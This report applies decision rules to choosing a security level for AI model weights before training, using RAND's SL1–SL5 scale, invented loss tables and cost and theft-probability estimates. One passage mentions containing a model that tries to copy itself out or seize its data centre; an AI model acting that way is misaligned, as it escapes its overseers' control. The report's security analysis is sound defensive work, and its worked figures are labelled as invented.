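# Decision rules for setting the default security level of AI model weights before training

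## What a default security level is and why it is set before training

A default security level is how strongly an AI developer protects a model's weights when a training run starts, before anyone has measured what the resulting model can do. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers who keep their models private have reason to guard the weights against criminals, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services. Strong protection takes months or years to build, but a developer learns how dangerous a model is only when training is well under way or over, so it has to choose a level in advance. Decision theory offers several rules for making that choice, and they can lead to different levels.

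### Model weights and theft

A model learns by processing large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who study the theft of these numbers, told SecurityWeek that "model weights" is a casual term for all of a model's trainable parameters. Both worked on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organization RAND (2024) that set out much of the subject's vocabulary. The study focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

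Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, they then need only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). An attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

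Customers of a private model normally reach it through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account or withdraw the model. These controls don't work on a stolen copy of the weights, because it runs on the thief's machines and anyone who has it can copy it again. A leaked model loses its lead as newer ones appear, and defenders may learn to cope with it, but nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

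All this applies only to weights that a developer means to keep private. Once it has published them, guarding its own copy achieves nothing.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks.

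| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, a cloud provider's ordinary site security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, logging of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
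| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so SL4, for example, includes every control from SL1 to SL3. RAND says only that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

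The opponent at SL3 is a criminal group or a rogue employee, and at SL4 it is a state. RAND defines SL4 as protection against the kind of operation that the top cyber-capable countries can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 as protection against the handful they prioritise. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In a press release on its study, RAND (2024) illustrated the gap between attackers. Against a victim with SL1 protection, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent.

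The scale does not specify which level a model needs. RAND observed only that security measures might in future be "applied by default to potentially risky models that have not yet been assessed". Several developers have since published their own policies on this, which a later section compares with the decision rules.

### The timing problem

SL1 and SL2 consist largely of commercial products and established good practice, and many organizations already have much of both in place. Higher levels take longer to build. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) translates SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, and allows six to 12 months to implement them. That range is a design target, and a developer starting from weak foundations could well take longer.

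There appears to be no published figure for how long SL4 takes to build. It probably takes longer than SL3, because at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Protection at those points has to come from specialized hardware, which may mean changing how data centres are set up.

SL5 takes years to reach. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the AI companies, aims to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of the group's standard, dated March 2026. They began with the requirements that have the longest lead times, such as shielded buildings and hardware procurement, because a developer cannot retrofit these on short notice. Chip makers also need years to develop new security features, so a developer that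 wants them has to request them while the chip is still being designed.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) qualifies the pessimism of 2024 by describing SL5 facilities that could be built today with proven technologies. These would house trained models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A dangerous model could run safely in such a facility, but the facility would not provide the security level in force when the model's training starts.

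Developers currently stand well short of SL5. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. If the report is right, the two companies have roughly the protection that RAND designed against criminals and insiders, but not what it designed against states.

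*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), a commentary that argues for much stricter protection, points out that a secure data centre takes years to build, while AI can advance within months. In a hypothetical case, a developer with SL2 protection starts training in January, tests the finished model in June and finds capabilities that need SL3. If it starts upgrading only then, it would reach SL3 between December and the following June, based on RAND's range. If the capabilities needed SL5, the developer would need a building that it has not yet designed.

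If tests after training show that a model needs stronger security, the developer could lock the model away until that security is ready. This helps prevent future thefts but leaves an expensive model idle. It also can't undo a theft that happened during training, when the weights already exist in unfinished form. RAND therefore lists training among the five environments in which weights need protection. If a thief copies a late version in May and the developer tests the finished model in June, the thief already has most of the capabilities the tests will find.

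OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August 2026, when it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities after internal tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including stronger weight protection and encryption, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as the first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for such models during development as well as before release. OpenAI was therefore strengthening protection for weights that already existed, and it had to pause some work because the existing protection fell short.

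Preparation can shorten the time it takes to reach a higher security level. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government pay for the groundwork, including small pilot facilities that could also serve as emergency housing for models found after training to be critical to secure. He argues that having the tools ready would keep the option open without slowing anyone down in the meantime. But someone has to build them before the need is clear, and he thinks the United States would be years from adequate protection if it needed it tomorrow. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that building security features in early is simpler and more cost-effective than retrofitting them, and sometimes necessary.

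### Protecting too little and protecting too much

A developer that chooses a security level before training may set it too low or too high. If the level is too low and the model turns out to be dangerous, an attacker may steal the weights, with the permanent consequences described above. If it is too high and the model turns out to be unremarkable, the developer has spent money and research time guarding something few capable attackers would have wanted.

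The second error hampers research as well as raising spending on security. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights; every program would first have to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. OpenAI, describing a wider tightening of the environments in which it trains and tests models, reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Because those changes covered more than weight protection, the report illustrates the kind of burden involved but can't be used to estimate the burden of any one level. Nevo adds that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not.

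He also observes that a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a breach of its systems could cause. A developer that counts only its own losses may therefore choose a lower security level than a government would choose for it. The next section estimates both kinds of loss.

A developer that sets the security level too high can lower it before the next run, although it cannot recover the lost money and months. Setting the level too low is harder to correct. This difference favours caution, but how much caution is warranted also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

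### Known, disputed and missing probabilities

A training outcome is what a training run produces. A developer may know a good deal about the chances of each outcome or almost nothing, and decision theorists have different names for these cases.

Under *risk*, the developer knows the probabilities, as a casino knows the odds at roulette. Under *ambiguity*, it has forecasts but cannot rely on any single one. For example, one team of forecasters might put the chance of a model with dangerous cyber skills at 2 per cent and another at 20 per cent (both figures are invented), without a track record good enough for the developer to choose between them. Under *ignorance*, the developer can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for assigning any of them a probability.

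Frontier training runs rarely fit the case of risk, because they are few and each differs from the last in size and method, so nobody can count frequencies as an insurer counts fires. Ambiguity is usually the fairest description, since earlier models and the scale of a planned run provide some information, though a run that relies on a new training method may come close to ignorance. Even when OpenAI could test Astra directly, it took more than three weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, and a forecast made before training has much less evidence to draw on.

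The chance of theft at a given security level is also disputed. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer could therefore forecast its model's capabilities perfectly and still be unsure how much SL4 would reduce the chance of theft.

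Four families of rules deal with these conditions. Minimizing expected loss means weighting the loss from each training outcome by its probability and choosing the level with the lowest average. This becomes difficult when the forecast has a fat tail, with extreme outcomes likely enough to dominate the average. Abraham Wald's maximin rule uses no probabilities and selects the level whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares each level with the best level for each possible outcome, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Ambiguity-averse rules use a range of probability distributions and give extra weight to the less favourable ones.

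## Building the loss table

Before a developer can apply any of these rules, it has to work out what each security level would cost under each training outcome. A loss table sets this out, with one row per level and one column per outcome. Each cell holds a sum:

*loss = protection cost + theft probability × damage from theft*

If protection costs $1 billion, thieves have a 20 per cent chance of success and a theft would do $40 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion + 0.2 × $40 billion, or $9 billion. The developer has to estimate all three inputs, and the published evidence for them is patchy.

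### Levels and outcomes

The rows are the levels that the developer could have in force on the day training starts. SL1 can be left out, since most frontier developers are past it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3, though some seemed to be much lower. She stressed that this was her own guess. SL2 can therefore be the starting point, with each protection cost measured as the extra cost of going beyond it. A developer that already has SL3 should delete the SL2 row and leave out what it has spent so far, because no choice it makes now will recover that money.

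Some security levels take too long to build before training starts, so their rows have to be removed from the table. A developer planning a run for next year, for example, would have to cross out SL5. The worked example below keeps SL5, so it suits a run several years away or a developer that began building early.

The columns are the training outcomes. Together they should cover everything the run might produce, without overlapping, and they should differ in what a thief could do with the result. The example has three:

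- **A:** an ordinary model, whose theft would mainly hurt its developer.
- **B:** a model that is dangerous in non-state hands, for instance because criminals or terrorists could use it for serious cyberattacks.
- **C:** a model that can automate AI research. A model that fits both B and C counts as C.

C has its own column because a state that stole a model capable of doing many of the critical parts of AI research could use it to build better models. Thiergart expects progress to accelerate once AI systems do this work.

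The choice of level should not affect which outcome occurs. If strict security slowed researchers so much that the run produced a weaker model, the developer should enter the lost value as a protection cost and leave the outcomes unchanged. Otherwise a level could look good only because it had made the model worse. The table does not include the chances of A, B and C, which are added later for the rules that need them.

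### What protection costs

Nobody appears to have published a price for SL3 or SL4. RAND's 2024 study notes that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, but gives no figures. A developer could still estimate its own cost for SL3 by going through RAND's later catalogue of 262 controls, which address 31 attack methods, and getting quotes for the controls it lacks. SL4 is harder to price this way because part of it depends on specialized hardware.

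Nevo gives a rough order of magnitude for SL5, writing that full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". His figure is for a national programme of government-owned sites run jointly with industry, so it doesn't estimate what a single developer would pay.

Equipment and guards are only part of the cost. If the developer has to wait for a secure site, its chips or its capital may sit idle. The best public estimate of what waiting costs comes from Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They built a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life, and calculated how much value it would lose by opening late:

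| Delay | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million |
| 6 months | $353 million |
| 1 year | $543 million |
| 18 months | $877 million |

At full capacity such a site would earn nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones well over $2 billion of revenue. The loss of value is much smaller because most of that revenue still arrives eventually.

The model was built to compare countries as locations for data centres, and its delays come from permits and grid connections, so it is an imperfect fit for security delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. They also note that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a year's delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $5.4 billion, and three months about $1.8 billion. A security delay might cost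 less, since the developer could use the chips for less sensitive work in the meantime. It might also cost more, because a developer that falls behind loses customers and tools that would have helped it build the next model.

Strict security also slows people down after the site has opened. According to Thiergart, dividing up information as strictly as secret US government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She doubts that frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and thinks government clearances take too long for an industry with so many foreign staff. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's review of existing standards, notes that a security team that wants to contain a suspected breach has to weigh the computing time that will be lost.

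None of these sources measures the slowdown, and security experts disagree about how large it would be. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless far fewer people had access, perhaps only the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The interviewees also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some thought limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, expect protecting research methods to conflict more sharply with productivity than protecting weights does, because the methods are spread across conversations, documents and people's memories.

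A developer can roughly estimate the cost of lost productivity by treating it as delay. If security makes researchers 10 per cent less productive for a year, the developer loses about five weeks of work. At the gigawatt site, that would cost between $500 million and $700 million.

The worked example uses invented protection costs of $0 for SL2, $1 billion for SL3, $6 billion for SL4 and $60 billion for SL5. The SL3 cost is equivalent to just under two months' delay at the gigawatt site, and the SL4 cost to just over a year's. The SL5 cost falls within Nevo's "tens of billions" and is about 9 per cent of the $670 billion that, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the biggest US technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026.

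The example assigns each cost in full to a single training run. This counts heavily against SL5, because a secure building can serve many runs. If the developer spread the $60 billion over five runs, each run's share would be $12 billion, but the slowdown in research would recur with every run.

### How likely theft is

The theft probability is the chance that at least one attacker obtains the weights while they are still worth stealing. It depends on both the security level and the training outcome, since a more dangerous model attracts more capable attackers. In RAND's classification, an amateur can spend up to $1,000 on one operation, a criminal syndicate up to $1 million, and a state up to $10 million on a standard operation. A state is unlikely to mount a top-priority operation for an ordinary model, but might well do so for one that can automate AI research.

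The most detailed public evidence is RAND's table of expert estimates. RAND scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, with each point standing for a 20-point band of probability. Here are some of the scores, converted into percentages:

| Attack method | Amateur | Professional hacker | Criminal group or insider | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
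| Tricking staff into giving access | 40–60 | 60–80 | Over 80 | Over 80 | Over 80 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | Up to 20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | Over 80 | Over 80 |
| Bribing staff | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 60–80 | 60–80 | Over 80 |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 40–60 | Over 80 |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | 20–40 | 60–80 |

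These figures are informed judgments. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and then debated the scores in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes the result as a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of their opinions, because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

Copying these percentages into a loss table would be a mistake. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, so most of the scores don't measure how much SL3 or SL4 would help. For attacks on a specific defence, the experts instead assumed that the defence was in place. An attack also counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A thief who needed three independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, would complete all three only about 22 per cent of the time.

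Other features of the scores are reasons to estimate a higher probability. Each score covers a single operation, and a developer may face many. If each operation had a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights, 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who fails by one route can also try another. RAND warns that the experts may have underestimated the threat, since states probably have methods that outsiders don't know about. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked several as liable to change very rapidly.

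No formula therefore converts RAND's scores into the chance of theft at a given security level. The probabilities in the worked example are invented. They keep only the general pattern that theft is less likely at higher levels and at least as likely for a dangerous model as for an ordinary one.

### How much damage theft would do

RAND's study rates how feasible theft is but doesn't estimate the damage. It describes assessing large-scale risk from a model as a new field. A developer can start by comparing each outcome with losses of a known size.

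For an ordinary model, the damage is mostly commercial. The thief saves the cost of training and may take some of the developer's customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them, and describe research advantages that took "years and billions of dollars" to establish. The example puts the damage in A at $2 billion.

The example's $40 billion loss for outcome B is about four times the cost of NotPetya, malware that wiped computers at many organizations. RAND cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for that attack. The comparison is loose because NotPetya was a single attack. Someone with a stolen model could launch many, though defenders would learn from the early ones. If the model helped someone build a biological weapon, the developer would also have to put a money value on deaths.

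Outcome C has no precedent. The example puts its loss at $400 billion. Nevo quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI may add $7 trillion a year to the world economy, and $400 billion is less than 6 per cent of that. The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't show that $400 billion is right. The damage could be many times larger if a hostile state gained a lasting military advantage, or much smaller if the state was about to build a similar system anyway.

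In every column, damage means the harm that theft adds to what would have happened without it. A thief who fails today may develop the same capability later, at lower cost. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models this process and concludes that raising the cost of acquiring a capability delays its acquisition for a limited time. The delay may be short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs $1 billion of computing today would need $125 million in two years, even if chip prices did not fall. Security that delays a thief by two years therefore prevents two years of harm, plus any permanent harm that defenders can avert by preparing in that time.

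### The worked table

These are the inputs to the example. **All of them are invented**, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Level | Protection cost | Theft probability in A (damage 2) | Theft probability in B (damage 40) | Theft probability in C (damage 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| SL3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| SL4 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| SL5 | 60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

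Multiplying each probability by the damage and adding the protection cost gives the loss table, with the lowest loss for each outcome in bold:

| Level | A: ordinary model | B: dangerous in non-state hands | C: can automate AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | **1** | 20 | 320 |
| SL3 | 1.2 | **9** | 241 |
| SL4 | 6.1 | 10 | 86 |
| SL5 | 60 | 62 | **80** |

If the developer knew which outcome was coming, it would choose SL2 for A, SL3 for B and SL5 for C. No level is best in all three columns, and none is worse than another in all three, so the developer can't choose a level from the table alone.

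Some of the margins are narrow. The break-even damage for a higher level is its extra cost divided by the reduction in theft probability. In C, going from SL4 to SL5 costs an extra $54 billion and lowers the probability by 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if a theft would do more than $360 billion of damage, which is not far below the example's $400 billion. Going from SL3 to SL4 in C breaks even at $12.5 billion, so SL4 would still be a better choice than SL3 even if the damage estimate were far too high.

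The theft probabilities matter just as much, and either extreme of the disagreement among RAND's experts would change the best level for C. If the optimists were right and SL3 cut the theft probability in C to 0.05, the loss at SL3 would fall to $21 billion and no higher level would be worth buying. If the pessimists were right and a state had a 0.8 chance of success at every level, SL2 would be best, because higher levels would not reduce the risk. Both groups would have reason to reject SL5, which is worth $60 billion only to someone who believes that states can defeat the lower levels but not SL5.

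Each cell is also an average of the losses with and without theft, weighted by their probabilities. At SL3 in C, the developer loses $1 billion if nobody steals the weights and $401 billion if somebody does, which gives the weighted average of $241 billion. The table treats the training outcome as unknown but the probability of theft as known. Someone who thought the theft probabilities worthless would have to split each column in two, one for theft and one for no theft.

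### Whose losses count

The damage figures include harm to everyone. A developer that counted only its own losses would enter lower figures, because much of the harm falls on others. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden flaws in an AI system for use in wartime, which doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

Suppose that the developer bears all the damage in A, where the loss is mostly commercial, but only a tenth of it in B and C. The shares are invented too. The damage it cares about is then $2 billion, $4 billion and $40 billion, and its private loss table looks like this:

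| Level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | **1** | 2 | 32 |
| SL3 | 1.2 | **1.8** | 25 |
| SL4 | 6.1 | 6.4 | **14** |
| SL5 | 60 | 60.2 | 62 |

SL5 is now worse than every other level in every column, so no sensible rule would select it, however likely the developer thought outcome C was. Even a developer that ignored only a little more than a tenth of the damage would prefer SL4 to SL5 in C. Legal liability, or the fear of losing customers after a breach, would move the developer's private table back towards the public one.

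Private accounting can also distort the cost side. When security delays a model, some customers will buy from a rival. The developer loses that revenue, but the customers lose much less, so the delay costs society less than it costs the company. A government that paid for part of the protection would correct for both distortions. The rest of this report uses the public table, which counts harm to everyone, because the developer's choice exposes everyone to the risk. A company that uses the private table is finding the best security level for itself rather than for society, and should say so.

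### Whether rivals protect similar models

The example also assumes that the thief can't steal a similar model from anyone else. If a rival has one with weaker protection, the thief can steal that instead, and the developer's own security prevents less harm.

Take outcome C and add a rival with an equally capable model at SL2, where thieves have a 0.8 chance of success. If the developer moves from SL2 to SL4, its own theft probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which on the original table prevents $240 billion of expected damage. But the improvement helps only if the rival's model stays safe, and that happens one time in five. The benefit shrinks to $48 billion. SL4 is still worth its $6 billion, but SL5 no longer pays: it would prevent another $12 billion of damage for another $54 billion in cost. (The calculation assumes that the two thefts are independent and that a second theft does no further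 damage.)

If the rival also moves to SL4, its upgrade prevents $192 billion of damage, four times as much as the developer's did, for the same $6 billion. Much of the value of the developer's security therefore depends on what others do, and each company has reason to wait. This is a strong argument for requiring similar protection from every developer of similar models, but a weaker one for a single developer to stay at SL2, because SL3 and SL4 both give a lower total loss in C than SL2, even with a careless rival.

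A thief may also be able to copy a capability without touching the weights, by training a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. In 2024 RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation only a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making progress this way. In April 2026 a memorandum from the White House science office, quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, mainly by entities based in China. The finding doesn't establish how much capability these campaigns captured. To the extent that they succeed, securing the weights prevents less harm than the table suggests.

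But strong security also has benefits that the table leaves out. Thiergart argues that it would still matter if China had caught up and released its own weights openly, because rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other's systems. She also wants data centres that can contain a model that tries to copy itself out or take control of them. Protection against sabotage and escape stays valuable when a rival's model leaks. A developer that takes these dangers seriously should add them to the table as further damage, with separate probabilities at each security level.

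### Whether strong security intensifies racing

Security might also change how hard developers race. If nobody can steal the leader's model, a rival can catch up only by developing faster, and it may cut its safety work to do so. A lead that is safe from theft is also worth more, so every developer has a stronger reason to spend heavily to gain it. On this argument, SL5 could make outcome C more dangerous even while making theft less likely.

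The reply is that weak security also intensifies the race. A developer that expects rivals to steal its model within months has little to gain from slowing down to test it, because the thieves won't wait. If it can keep its lead, it has time to be careful. Theft also brings rivals level, and Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage to rise most steeply at that point. The reply is persuasive only if the leader uses its time for safety, which strong security does not force it to do.

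The loss table at least shows how large the racing effect would have to be to change the choice of level. On these invented figures, SL5 beats SL4 by only $6 billion in C, so racing is a serious objection to SL5, because a small increase in it would make SL4 the better level. SL4 beats SL3 by $155 billion, so racing would have to do enormous harm to justify stopping at SL3.

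## Choosing by expected loss when the capability forecast has a fat tail

To minimize expected loss, a developer multiplies each loss in the table by the probability of its column, adds up the results in each row and chooses the level with the smallest total.

Suppose the developer puts the chance of an ordinary model (A) at 90 per cent, of a model that is dangerous in non-state hands (B) at 9 per cent, and of a model that can automate AI research (C) at 1 per cent. These probabilities are invented, like the rest of the worked example. In billions of dollars, the calculation gives:

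| Level | Share from A | Share from B | Share from C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.90 |
| SL3 | 1.08 | 0.81 | 2.41 | **4.30** |
| SL4 | 5.49 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.25 |
| SL5 | 54.00 | 5.58 | 0.80 | 60.38 |

The rule selects SL3. Outcome C has a 1 per cent chance but accounts for more than half of the expected loss at SL3.

Averaging makes most sense for choices that recur. An insurer covering thousands of buildings pays out close to the expected amount each year, so lowering that amount lowers what it actually pays. But a developer makes only a few frontier runs, and one theft in outcome C would wipe out the savings from many well-judged ordinary runs. Defenders of the rule also have an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions will choose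 as if minimizing an expected loss. But the losses in that proof measure how bad the outcomes are, and dollars are a fair substitute only if losing $400 billion is ten times as bad as losing $40 billion.

### How far the inputs can move

Whether SL3 is a safe choice depends on how wrong the inputs could be. If the chance of B stays at 9 per cent and any increase in the chance of C comes from A, SL4 has a lower expected loss than SL3 once the chance of C exceeds about 2.8 per cent. SL5 has a lower expected loss than SL4 only once the chance of C exceeds about 90 per cent, because SL5 costs the developer $54 billion more whatever the run produces. Even if C were impossible, SL3 would beat SL2 as long as the chance of B was at least 1.8 per cent.

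Changing the damage estimate for C has a similar effect to changing its probability, since the rule multiplies the two. With the chance of C at 1 per cent, SL4 becomes the best level if a theft in C would do more than about $1.1 trillion of damage, rather than the assumed $400 billion. SL5 becomes the best level above about $36 trillion.

If the developer could always pick the best level for the coming outcome, its average loss would be $2.51 billion instead of $4.30 billion. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth about $1.8 billion, provided it arrived in time for the developer to build the required security level.

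### Forecasting capability before training

Real forecasts are far from perfect. The most reliable ones come from scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's average error in predicting text to the computing power and data used to train it. Before starting a large training run, a developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve and predict the error of a much larger one.

The harm a thief could do with a stolen model depends on which tasks it can complete, and average prediction error doesn't measure this directly. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it will succeed in about 60 per cent of attempts. A smooth improvement in accuracy can therefore produce a sudden jump in what a stolen model could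 do, and the curve for average error doesn't show where that jump will come. The curve also leaves out what the developer adds later, such as further training on particular tasks and software tools.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take a similar view of computing power in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A developer can measure and forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer attention. They consider a model's capabilities a better proxy. In theory, the ideal basis for a decision would be estimates of risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but they found such estimates still highly unreliable.

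Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work towards that number because they can test components and count flights. No comparable record exists for stolen frontier models. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still describe a lack of stable scientific consensus and consider the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the systems built around it.

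Measurements of finished models also leave wide margins of error. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold if the first rate continued and less than fourfold at the second. In March, a correction to METR's method cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR gave only a lower bound for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", because it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

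The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert in its surveys was substantially underestimating progress. If that also holds for the capabilities in outcome C, a developer that takes its 1 per cent estimate from such experts should raise it. The finding doesn't establish how large the increase should be, and benchmark scores don't directly measure the ability to automate research.

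In the worked example, an error of less than two percentage points would change the selected level, and nothing in this evidence suggests that anyone can forecast outcome C that precisely. The imprecision also leaves room for wishful thinking. A developer that persuaded itself to lower its estimate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent would save $5 billion in protection costs, and nobody could prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits based on estimated risk may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates, and recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

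### Replacing three outcomes with a fat tail

The three-column table rests on the strong assumption that no theft can do more than $400 billion of damage. A developer that doubts this could add more columns for worse outcomes, but the last column would still set a maximum. It could instead replace the columns with a continuous distribution that assigns some probability to every size of damage.

The usual choice for extreme events is the Pareto distribution. Let *D* be the damage from a theft in billions of dollars, and let the chance that it exceeds *x* be

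*P(D > x) = x^(−a)*, for *x* of at least 1.

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the probability falls as damage increases. Each tenfold increase in damage divides the probability by about 3 if *a* is 0.5, by 10 if *a* is 1, and by about 32 if *a* is 1.5. For these values of *a*, the chance of damage above $400 billion is 5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and about 0.01 per cent respectively. The original forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of at least $40 billion in damage and a 1 per cent chance of at least $400 billion, which corresponds to an exponent between about 0.6 and 0.8.

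The expected damage is the area under the curve *x^(−a)*, plus 1 for the first billion, which every theft causes. If *a* is 1 or less, this area is infinite. Larger damages become less likely, but not fast enough to stop the average from growing. To get a finite number the developer has to choose a cap *M* and count any greater damage as *M*. The mean is then

*1 + (M^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)*, or *1 + ln M* when *a* = 1.

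In billions of dollars, the cap and the exponent give these means:

| Cap on damage | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 631 | 12.5 | 3.0 |

SL4 costs $5 billion more than SL3 and lowers the theft probability by 0.4 in outcome C, so it breaks even at a damage of $12.5 billion. If the reduction were the same whatever the damage, SL4 would pay for itself whenever the mean damage exceeded that figure. With an exponent of 0.5, the mean reaches $12.5 billion when the cap is about $46 billion. With an exponent of 1, the cap has to be about $99 trillion, which is of the same order as the world's annual economic output. With an exponent of 1.5, the mean never rises above $3 billion, so SL4 never pays for itself.

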